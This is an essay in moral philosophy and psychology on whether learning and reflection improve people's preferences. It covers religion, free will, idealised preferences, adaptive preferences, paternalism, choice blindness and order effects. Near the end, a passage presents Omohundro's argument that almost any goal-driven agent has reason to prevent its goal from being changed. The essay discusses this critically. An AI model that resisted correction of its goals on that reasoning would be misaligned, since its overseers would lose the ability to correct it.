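Physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Losing faith in God or belief in free will seems more likely to make a difference. A commenter on Dai's essay observed that when people learn that humans are physical systems, some deny it, some adjust their idea of free will to fit, and some conclude that nobody has free will.

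*Science-informed normativity* (2022) argues that even people who start with very similar values can end up with very different ones. Suppose two people who dislike coercion come to see their own minds as collections of competing parts. One of them might decide that coercion within a mind is bad too, and let the moral part overrule the other parts less often. If the second person doesn't, the two will live differently even though they learned the same thing.

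The evidence on religion comes from people who have left one. *Religious residue* (2021), by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues, reports three studies comparing currently, formerly and never religious people, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The studies found that some religious psychology and behaviour persisted after people stopped identifying with a religion. In a 2019 survey cited by Religion News Service, 44 percent of Americans said that belief in God is necessary for being moral and having good values. If they were right, people who left a religion might be expected to change a great deal.

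For example, people who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop, according to Emma Young in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. Van Tongeren takes this as a lingering effect of religion. But Young points out that many people who are not religious also volunteer, and that being a volunteer may be an important part of anyone's identity, which would make the habit hard to break whatever they believed.

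These studies also don't isolate the effect of a new world-model. The Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away* explains that some people leave religion because they no longer believe in God, but others dislike the rules or feel no connection with God. Some Americans stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election and may have gone on believing as before. If they still believed in God, they didn't have to decide whether to keep, rebuild or drop the values that depended on that belief.

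Not everything that survives looks like the result of careful thought. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reports that negative religious beliefs can linger as well. If someone keeps both her generosity and her fear of hell, both are probably habits of mind that outlasted the beliefs around them, rather than one she deliberately kept and one she overlooked.

Researchers have tried to change people's beliefs about free will experimentally. The best-known study is by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008). *The value of believing in free will* (Zwaan 2013) describes its first experiment, which Zwaan was trying to repeat. Participants read either a passage arguing against free will or a neutral one, and answered questions about their beliefs and mood. Then they did 20 sums in their heads. The researchers told them that because of a programming fault, the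 answer to each sum would appear on the screen, but they could remove it by pressing the space bar. Leaving it there counted as cheating. Those who had read the passage against free will cheated more often.

Other researchers then ran similar experiments and reported that weakening belief in free will made people more aggressive, conformist and prejudiced, according to *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Two Japanese-Translated Scales*. Together, these results suggested that morality depended on a belief that science might take away.

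The original result has not replicated well. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found in 2015 that arguments against free will had no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5* then tested whether that failure came from a passage that was too hard to understand and an unreliable measure of belief. The team revised both, but according to FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the revisions made no difference. Another series of five studies, the largest with 982 participants, also largely failed to reproduce the original findings.

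Other research had reported that people with a weakened belief in free will slowed down less after a mistake, which psychologists treat as a sign of weaker self-control. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated that experiment with a larger sample in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* and could not reproduce the effect.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. Passages arguing against free will reliably lowered people's belief in it, at least on questionnaires. But the apparent effects on social behaviour came mainly from studies with too few participants to trust. Nautilus' *Do we have free will?* describes the effect of such manipulations as small and temporary.

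This is good evidence that reading a short essay against free will doesn't make people cheat, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they became convinced that they had no free will. A few paragraphs are unlikely to overturn a lifelong belief, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who leave a religion, by contrast, have made a real change and lived with it, although they weren't randomly assigned to leave.

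## Acting on what someone would want if better informed

A guest asks Ana for orange juice, but she finds only lemonade in the fridge, so she brings him that. She assumes he would have asked for lemonade if he had looked in the fridge. Yudkowsky used a similar request to introduce the idea that we can help people by working out what they would want if they knew what we know.

Suppose a dying man asks his daughter to arrange a burial rite that will cost most of his savings, because he believes it will save his soul. She is sure he has no soul, and she thinks that if he agreed with her, he would rather leave the money to his grandchildren. The reasoning that led Ana to the lemonade seems to imply that the daughter should bury him cheaply, but most people would find that much harder to accept.

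Part of the difference is practical. The guest will agree about the fridge as soon as he looks, and he can hand the glass back. The father has heard his daughter's opinion of souls for years and rejects it, and he won't be there to object to a cheap coffin. But correcting the father would also affect his request differently.

### Means and ends

The guest wanted a cold drink, and orange juice was one way of getting it. In a similar example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to use a bottle that contains petrol. Anyone who stops him corrects his belief about how to get the drink, and he still wants gin.

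The father also wants the rite as a means, to save his soul, but if his daughter is right, nothing will save it, and she has no better means to offer him. She has to guess what he would care about instead, which depends on the rest of his character. He might want to help his grandchildren, or he might still want the rite because his parents had it.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers a boy who wants to be a paleontologist but grows up to choose another career. Tomasik thinks the man probably hasn't violated the boy's preference. The boy wrongly predicted what he would enjoy as an adult, but his underlying preference was to do whatever would make him happy, and he still has that preference as a man.

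That is a fair description of many boys. But a boy might have wanted somebody to find the missing fossils, whether or not digging made him happy. If he no longer cares about this as a man, he has changed what he wants for its own sake. We should be careful with Tomasik's kind of explanation, because we could describe almost any change of values as a better guess about what brings happiness, but that would assume happiness was the only end all along.

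### The better-informed adviser

An idealised preference is what someone would want if better informed and thinking more clearly. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires one at a time by having the person picture the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect the desire. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and a desire that would survive it rational. For example, a woman might have avoided dogs since one bit her when she was four. If her aversion would fade once she had reminded herself often enough how rarely dogs bite, it isn't rational in Brandt's sense. If she just dislikes the smell of dogs, repeated reminders may not change that, in which case her dislike is rational in his sense.

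It would be a mistake, though, to give people whatever their fully informed selves would want for themselves. A fully informed traveller has no use for a guidebook. Peter Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. Let A be an ordinary person and A+ the same person with complete knowledge of himself and his situation, who never errs in choosing means to his ends. In a passage from 1986 that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton asks A+ what he "would want his non-idealized self A to want". In short:

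*X* is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want *X*, were A+ in A's actual condition and circumstances.

A person's informed self (A+) can want the actual person (A) to want something, such as a guidebook. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. His informed self knows that clear liquids would help him and would want him to want them. Railton adds that Lonnie might come to want them without an adviser, because if he happens to drink some and feels better, he will tend to want them the next time he is ill.

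Even this careful wording has a flaw, which the 2007 post illustrates with a case from a philosophy class. Suppose A's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was. A+ shares this desire but is far cleverer than A. When A+ imagines being in A's condition, he imagines a catastrophic decline and so would want to die, even though A hasn't declined. The philosopher Liz Harman suggested reading the desire as being about A from the start. A+ then wants only that A not become less intelligent than A already is.

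Yudkowsky calls a person's idealised preference their extrapolated volition. In 2004 he proposed a version for the whole of humanity, coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes they would share. Some of these improvements don't involve better information. A man who became more like the person he wishes he were might lose his love of gossip, even though it never depended on a factual mistake.

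On Arbital, Yudkowsky says the best justification for extrapolated volition would be that we know of no better candidate for the theory we would reach if we thought for longer. He also wants people to stay aware of whether the idea still seems good to them apart from any theory, and to be ready to abandon it if it turns out to have large problems.

### The argument for idealising

Subjectivists hold that things are good for a person because that person wants them, or has some similar attitude toward them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, names Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Brandt and Railton among the many philosophers who have developed or endorsed the view that only informed wants count. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

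1. What is good for people depends on what they want.
2. People sometimes want a thing only because they misunderstand it, and then getting it may do them no good.
3. There is a fact about what each person would want if they fully understood their options.
4. These informed wants are still the person's own, so they can determine what is good for that person.
5. Therefore, what is good for people is what they would want if fully informed.

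Hedonists reject the opening premise, but the argument isn't addressed to them. Hawkins attributes its appeal to subjectivists' reluctance to call something good for people who don't see it as good themselves. Hawkins adds that any plausible theory must still conflict with some of what people think and want.

Misunderstanding can lead people to want what would be bad for them. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting what would be good for them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but love it at the first bite.

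Whether informed wants are still the person's own depends on what the information does. If it only helps a person's better-informed self find means to the person's ends, that adviser seems unnecessary. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* points out that we could simply ask what would best achieve those ends. According to the post's comments, Railton's answer was that learning a great deal might change a person's ends as well. The post then describes people who would want to count blades of grass if they learned all the facts about snails. It is hard to believe that counting grass is good for them now. One commenter found this a powerful objection but suggested, without endorsing it, that a defender of Railton could accept that counting grass would be good for such people and add that we have little reason to think real people are like them.

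Zhuang gives a more ordinary case. David is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Would David's informed self want him to go? If we say yes because David already loves music, then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, which Railton hoped to avoid. If we say yes because his informed self has come to love music, it is unclear why that should matter to a David who feels nothing when he hears it. If we say that we can't know, Zhuang thinks Railton's theory becomes circular, because we would first have to know that music is good for David.

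The last objection is weak, since there can be a fact about what an informed David would want even if nobody else can discover it. But Zhuang is right to doubt that a love of music carries authority if only the adviser has it. Whether David himself would enjoy the festival seems to be what matters.

### One adviser, many lives

In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati separately argued that nobody could be the adviser. To compare all the lives open to a woman, such as becoming a nun, becoming a soldier or having six children, her informed self has to know what each would be like from the inside. Some experiences also depend on not having had others. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can no longer find out what each possible first kiss would have been like.

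Sobel considered having the adviser live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But we have no idea what someone who remembered thousands of incompatible lives would want, or whether she would be sane. She might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Rosati objects that how people respond to information depends on their character. A shy woman and a reckless one could learn the same facts about life in the army and react quite differently. The adviser must also have some character. If she keeps the shy woman's, she can't fully appreciate the reckless life, but if she loses it, the shy woman has little reason to trust her.

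Defenders don't have to require that the adviser live every life. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis required only perfectly accurate imagination. Most advice also concerns just a few nearby options. Lonnie's adviser has to compare milk with clear liquids, which she can do without knowing what it is like to be a nun. These replies support the everyday use of idealised preferences better than they support the claim that a fully informed self determines everything that is good for a person. In 2009 Sobel still thought that theories based on informed desires were the most plausible available, though he said he had not answered all the serious criticisms of them.

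### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why subjectivists, who believe that our wants make things good for us, want to improve those wants before consulting them. He compares this to checking a watch's battery before reading the time. The check makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter.

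Defenders of idealising could say that it gives more believable answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs some further reason in its favour, since people could construct many theories to fit the same answers. Defenders could also say that we ordinarily trust people's wants more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch thinks we do this because we ordinarily see value as independent of our wants and expect informed people to be better at detecting it. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value is in a better position.

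Sobel answers that the informed self can be right about what each option would be like, which is a fact but not a fact about value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would vary the order, have them clear their palate between tastes, and make sure they hadn't just brushed their teeth. We can see the point of these precautions without knowing which flavour they will prefer. Sobel also argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it is. In his example, a woman wanted a happy marriage to her sweetheart, but no such marriage was available. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

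Sobel's reason for idealising is good, but it supports only improving what a person knows. Suppose Ana's friend refuses the operation because he thinks it would leave his leg numb. Someone should tell him that it wouldn't. But if he has an accurate idea of what life afterwards would be like, and refuses because he doesn't want surgeons to destroy part of his brain, Sobel's argument gives Ana no reason to ask what he would want if he were braver.

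Eden Lin argues, in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize*, that even Sobel's cases don't require an informed self. Lin proposes asking whether a person's ordinary, unimproved attitudes favour a thing in the possible world where they have it. In the world where the woman marries her sweetheart, she doesn't favour the marriage, so it isn't good for her there. In the world where someone eats the pineapple, he loves it, so it is good for him there.

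This is simpler, and it explains why David's own enjoyment of the festival matters more than his adviser's. It also avoids the problem of the first kiss, because people can have attitudes toward the life they are living without knowing every other life. But it seems to favour anything that makes people like what they get. If the operation made Ana's friend indifferent to injury and content to be that way, his contentment would count in favour of the operation. Anyone objecting on his behalf would have to appeal to what he wanted before the operation, or to something other than his attitudes.

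### Choosing how to idealise

Even if an informed self could exist, there might be several, and they might disagree. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. If you are an altruist and learn that it would do the same to you, should your informed self have read it? Before reading it, you might see the book as a kind of brainwashing or as a view of life you had been missing, but afterward you would see it as the latter.

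The order in which people learn things may also matter. Someone who reads the novel before working in a hospital might end up with different values from someone who reads it afterwards, even though both have had the same experiences.

Carlsmith also imagines an informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in patterns. The patterns compute something Carlsmith has no concept for and probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious that he can't see or has simply become an alien.

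Full information doesn't tell people how to settle conflicts between the things they want for their own sake, even though it looks like the best candidate for a procedure we could choose without relying on anybody's preferences. Philosophers therefore add calm, empathy or a vivid imagination, and each addition needs a defence. Carlsmith asks why we should trust what people want when they are calm over what they want when they are worked up, if there is no independent truth about value that being calm would help them see.

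Letting each person choose their own procedure works poorly for the many people who have no settled opinion about it, or have several that conflict. Others would choose badly by their own later standards, for example by fixing their present beliefs in place before they had learned much. Using the procedure that people would choose once idealised is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what they would choose. Requiring a procedure to endorse itself doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also endorse the brainwashing.

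The idea is still useful, because different procedures may give similar results, or at least have many conclusions in common. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible informed selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. Tomasik also admits in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that there is more than one possible procedure and that they might give very different results. He finds this troubling but thinks it better to pick a plausible procedure than to avoid idealising altogether.

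Carlsmith concludes that informed selves are possible advisers whose authority he can accept or refuse. A friend worried that the friend's ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self and its values. Even if every procedure led to the same person, the friend could still decide how to respond.

That seems sensible for someone thinking about his own life, but it causes difficulty for anyone who wants to use idealised preferences to help others. If choosing a procedure is partly a matter of preference, Ana has to decide what counts as reflection when she asks what her friend would want on reflection. She could easily choose the kind that leads him to agree with her. An AI acting on humanity's extrapolated volition would face the same choice for everyone. Limiting the AI to wishes that people share would help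 with disagreements between people, but its designers would still have to decide which version of each person to consult.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Leaving people's preferences alone looks worst when hardship has shaped them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was interested in people who, without noticing, stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasted them with people who deliberately train themselves to want less.

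The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes satisfied desires a poor measure of how well the very poor are doing. People who have been hungry or powerless all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want no more than seems possible. Sen also cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did, although the widows were very probably no healthier. The answers concern health, not preferences, and some of the widows may just have thought it pointless to complain to an interviewer. But they make it more plausible that deprived people can come to regard a bad state as normal.

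Martha Nussbaum describes women in a poor, dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way to live and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. After the programme, they began to demand better conditions.

Idealising works well for these women because they lacked information, but it works less well for a woman who knows exactly how other women live and believes that she deserves less. Anita Superson argued in 2005 that tests of informed desire fail to exclude such preferences. We could add a condition, such as that the informed self must respect herself as an equal. That would give an answer most of us like, but the answer would depend on the condition about equality, and a subjectivist has to explain where that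 condition came from. Some philosophers give up on wants as the basis of welfare. Nussbaum turned to a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, and Richard Arneson moved from a subjectivist theory to an objectivist one. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) treats adaptive preferences (preferences that people have fitted to their circumstances) as one of three difficulties for theories of welfare.

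Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences count against idealising, because it is a mistake to erase or replace them by appealing to what people would want under ideal conditions. A subjectivist who considers only people's actual attitudes can still say that there is more to the welfare of people with adaptive preferences than satisfying those preferences.

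We can see the attraction of this if we suppose that Ana's friend gave up hill walking after his injury, took up chess, and now says he never cared much for hills. A helper would be wrong, and rather insulting, to discount his love of chess as a mere product of injury, because chess really is good for him. But if his leg healed and he would be delighted to be back on the hills, walking would be good for him too. We can try to treat his leg without first deciding which preference is his true one.

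The same approach suits the women in Andhra Pradesh. It was enough to bring information and clean water and see whether the women wanted them, without deciding that their old contentment was invalid. A woman who still prefers her old life when she has a real alternative has given much better evidence than one who has never had any choice. The evidence isn't perfect, because people can go on believing they deserve little long after their circumstances improve.

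### Overriding people for their own good

Paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good, seems to be the most serious objection to replacing their preferences. Hedonists sometimes face this charge too. *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) calls it paternalistic to insist that happiness is what's good for someone who cares more about truth, however well informed that person is. Subjectivists who appeal to idealised preferences avoid this fault, but they may be more tempted to interfere, because they can tell people that overriding their choices gives them what they really want.

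A theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself give anyone permission to impose it. Even if Lonnie's friends are certain that he needs clear liquids, they may not pour them down his throat. John Stuart Mill thought that we may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, Mill would normally have us warn him and let him decide. So even a plain mistake about means justifies force only when we can't tell the person about it.

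We can't inform some people, such as unconscious patients, so doctors often ask their relatives what the patients would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and his colleagues found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 percent of the time. They were predicting what patients actually wanted, which is presumably easier than predicting what patients would want if they knew everything.

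Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that the philosopher Toby Ord would accept a day of torture in return for ten years of happy life. Tomasik would vehemently refuse, and his first reaction is that people who accept such trades have misjudged them. But if someone made this choice after careful thought, perhaps after trying a little torture to see how bad it was, Tomasik might let them go ahead. He allows that some people may just want different things than he does. This is a reasonable way to use idealised preferences, because a person who may not understand torture can find out what it is like, and Tomasik doesn't decide for them what they would want.

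The daughter can do something similar while her father is alive. She can tell him why she doubts that the rite will save anybody, what it costs and what the money would mean to his grandchildren. She can also ask whether he would want the rite if he were wrong about his soul. He might say that in that case she should keep the money, and she would then at least know what his wish depends on. But if he has heard all this and still asks for the rite, she should arrange it. She may well be right about what he would want as an unbeliever, but he is a believer, and he asked her because he trusted her to do it.

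## When reflection makes preferences worse

The daughter hopes that her father will think about the burial rite and change his mind. Like most people, she assumes that reflection improves a preference as long as the facts are right. The opposing view is that reflection can do harm even then. A person can learn only true things, reflect on them, and end up with a new preference that is no better than the old one, and may lose something worth keeping in the process.

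Accepting this view doesn't mean recommending that people keep false beliefs or denying that reflection often helps. The view goes further than the objections to idealised preferences because it applies to ordinary people thinking about what they want, while those objections concerned an imaginary adviser with perfect information.

There are four reasons to take seriously the possibility that reflection makes preferences worse. People may reason badly about their own wants. The order in which they hear arguments may determine what they conclude. They will probably approve of whatever they become, so their approval does little to prove that their preferences improved. And when they reason, they may leave out things they care about but can't put into words.

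### Jam and posters

In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, which publishes a teaching version of the experiment. After tasting the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote down why they had chosen their university subject.

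The second group's ratings correlated fairly well with the experts', at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among the students who had analysed their reasons, the correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people giving reasons mention whatever is easy to describe, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with how much they liked the jam, and then adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote.

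The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises doubts about the jam study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving their reasons, so they may have mixed the jams up. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after each taste and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to prove anything. The students may also have made their ratings match their reasons because they thought the experimenters would check.

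A more basic doubt is whether the experts' opinion matters, since someone who likes the 44th-best jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues accepted this point in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) and ran an experiment where people later judged their own choices.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a poster to take home while nobody was watching. Of the 21 women who hadn't analysed the posters, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

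About 25 days later, an experimenter reached 40 of the women by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale with an average of about zero, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26. On the day they chose their posters, the two groups had liked them equally.

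The women who wrote down their reasons found about twice as many things to like as to dislike in the humorous posters, although women who gave no reasons clearly preferred the paintings. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet, which seems to be why giving reasons misled them. Giving reasons also reduced satisfaction most among women who had taken few art courses, perhaps because they had fewer words for what they saw.

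Wilson and colleagues think the women's usual taste came back once they stopped analysing. The experiment can't establish this, because the evidence comes mostly from the women who analysed their reasons and chose a humorous poster, and the telephone calls reached only six of them. If the explanation is right, reflection only hid the original preference, though for long enough to cause a bad choice. That would still matter a great deal to Ana's friend, who can't undo an operation if the original preference returns 25 days later.

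Suppose he lists the advantages and disadvantages of the operation. He will readily write down better sleep and easier stairs, but he may record his wish to keep his brain as it is only as "feels wrong", which looks weak beside them. If he then decides by comparing the entries, he may ignore what he cares about most. But a feeling he can't explain could also be squeamishness. Wilson and colleagues themselves give racial prejudice as an example of a reaction that people would do well to examine.

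### How far the results reach

These experiments don't show that people should stop thinking and trust their unconscious minds. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis did claim something like that, after a study by his team in which 60 percent of people who solved anagrams for a few minutes chose the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25 percent of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. According to The MIT Press Reader, many researchers couldn't reproduce the effect, and a Dutch experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction under any condition tested. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, by Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, makes the separate claim that too much thinking makes people's preferences less consistent.

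Choosing jam is also very different from making a moral judgement. The students spent a few minutes on something most of them had probably never thought about, and nobody told them anything new about it, whereas Ana has learned a good deal about pain and can think about it for years. A later study, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, suggests that analysing reasons affects moral judgement too, by making people's answers to moral dilemmas depend more on whether an action would break a moral rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one thinks such rules matter, and a panel of experts can't settle that the way it could for jam.

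People may also understand their own choices better than the jam study implies. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the team compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the person who had made them, so people weren't simply working out their reasons from their own behaviour.

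The two sets of results are compatible because the homes came with a list of features, while the students had to find their own words for a taste or a painting. Reflection is therefore probably most reliable for the parts of a decision that people can easily describe. If so, Ana's friend should trust his thoughts about sleep and stairs more than his account of why the operation feels wrong.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

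Choice blindness is the failure to notice when somebody swaps the thing you chose for the thing you rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice.

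People noticed at once that they had been shown the face they rejected in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. The figure was at most 26 percent even when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Many gave reasons as confidently as they did for their real choices, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one.

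The same trick works on moral opinions. In the survey reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 69 percent of people missed at least one of two reversals of their own answers, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said. A recent review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, says that switching people's answers can durably change their attitudes. *Does choice change preferences?* describes one possible explanation, which is that people with vague preferences work out what they like from what they remember choosing. For example, a person who remembers buying a shampoo assumes there was a good reason for it.

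If so, someone who reflects on a preference may be inventing reasons for it, and might then come to believe them. But choice blindness looks less extreme in later experiments. People detected 40.5 percent of switches in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, they detected about 34 percent with neutral faces and 18 percent with sad ones.

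The largest test took place in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran an online political survey that 3,106 people completed. The program moved some of their answers just past the middle of the scale, to the opposite side. People let 55 percent of the 4,848 altered answers stand, but they were less confident in these than in their real answers. The program then displayed a message that their views were closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5 percent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of a group with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily have been chance. An earlier Swedish study had found that voters did change their intentions.

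Some people may notice the switch and keep quiet. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that people's pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they said anything, and concluded that they were reluctant to report what they had detected. That would explain the silence, but the people who praised features of a face they had rejected still gave reasons that weren't theirs. Ana's friend could do the same if a doctor misremembered him as keen on the operation and asked him why.

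### Which argument comes first

Even people who know their own reasons may end up with different preferences depending on the order in which they hear other people's arguments. Someone who updates beliefs about facts by Bayes' theorem reaches the same probabilities whichever piece of evidence comes first, but no similar theorem covers arguments about what to value. If argument *A* changes a preference *u* to *A*(*u*) and argument *B* changes it to *B*(*u*), then *A*(*B*(*u*)) need not equal *B*(*A*(*u*)), because the first argument heard can change how convincing the second one seems.

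Suppose Ana's friend first reads an essay about keeping one's mind intact and finds it convincing. When a former patient then tells him she is much happier after the operation, he may think she has lost the part of her that would have objected. If he had met her first, he might have found the essay precious and a little cruel.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In 2012, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which professional philosophers and other people judged the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

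Ana's friend could hear the arguments again in a different order and see whether he reaches the same conclusion. But he can't undo having heard them the first time, and he may now judge them by the conclusion he reached then. Being happy with that conclusion wouldn't show that the order did no harm, because he would probably have been just as happy with the conclusion a different order would have led him to.

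His regret would be more informative than his contentment. Regret is some evidence that a change was a mistake, but contentment is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a complete and lasting change would produce contentment whether it was good or bad. People don't always approve of what reflection has done to them. The women with the posters, for example, changed their preferences, acted on them and were less pleased a few weeks later.

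### Protecting a goal from change

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any agent with a goal has a reason to keep it:

1. The agent judges every action by how well the results would serve its present goal.
2. Changing its goal, or letting someone else change it, is one of these actions.
3. With a different goal, it would later work towards different results.
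4. Those results will usually serve the present goal less well.
5. So the agent usually has a reason to prevent the change.

In his example, an agent that loves books considers what would happen if an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them. It would stop collecting books and start destroying them, which would be terrible by its present standards, however much it would enjoy the fires.

Omohundro allowed for two exceptions. An agent may have preferences about its own preferences, and it may gain from changing its goal where others can see, for instance by acquiring a taste for revenge that will deter attackers. Both apply to people, who often want to be kinder or less jealous than they are.

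The argument explains why an agent would resist changes to its preferences, but not why anyone else should want it to succeed. The book-burner has the same reason to avoid becoming a book-lover. So the argument can't show that a particular preference is worth keeping, and it gives only limited support to people who distrust reflection.

niplav describes a dilemma for preference utilitarians, who want to help others by satisfying their preferences. If they count only the preferences of existing people, and every stable preference includes a preference for its own survival, they have to help people keep their current values, which rules out moral growth. If they also count the preferences that people might have, they should fill the world with people bred to be extremely glad they were born, whether or not these people enjoy their lives.

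niplav doesn't expect the first problem to arise much in practice, because human preferences are probably never consistent enough to stabilise. There is another reason to doubt it. Ana wants her friend to be free of pain, and she has reason to keep wanting this while he needs her help. Once he has recovered for good, the want could fade without making anything worse by its own standard. A preference for *X* is a reason to go on preferring *X* only as long as the preference helps to bring *X* about.

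### Choosing for a self that doesn't exist yet

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

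When he does ask in middle age, Parfit finds it understandable that his wife might think the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Yet the older man has a reason the young man would have wanted to hear if he has since seen estates broken up and the peasants left worse off, but not if he has just grown fond of his library.

The young Russian knows what he is afraid of becoming, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices where people don't know what they would become. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but you can't know what it is like until you have done it, and their enthusiasm may be a result of becoming vampires. Her main real example is having a first child. Parents often can't imagine beforehand how they will feel about the child, and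 the child may change what they care about most.

Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by working out how much they would value each outcome. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. That question may suit somebody thinking of having a child, but it is a poor basis for consenting to brain surgery. Ana's friend could be very curious about what life is like when you don't mind pain and still have good reasons to refuse.

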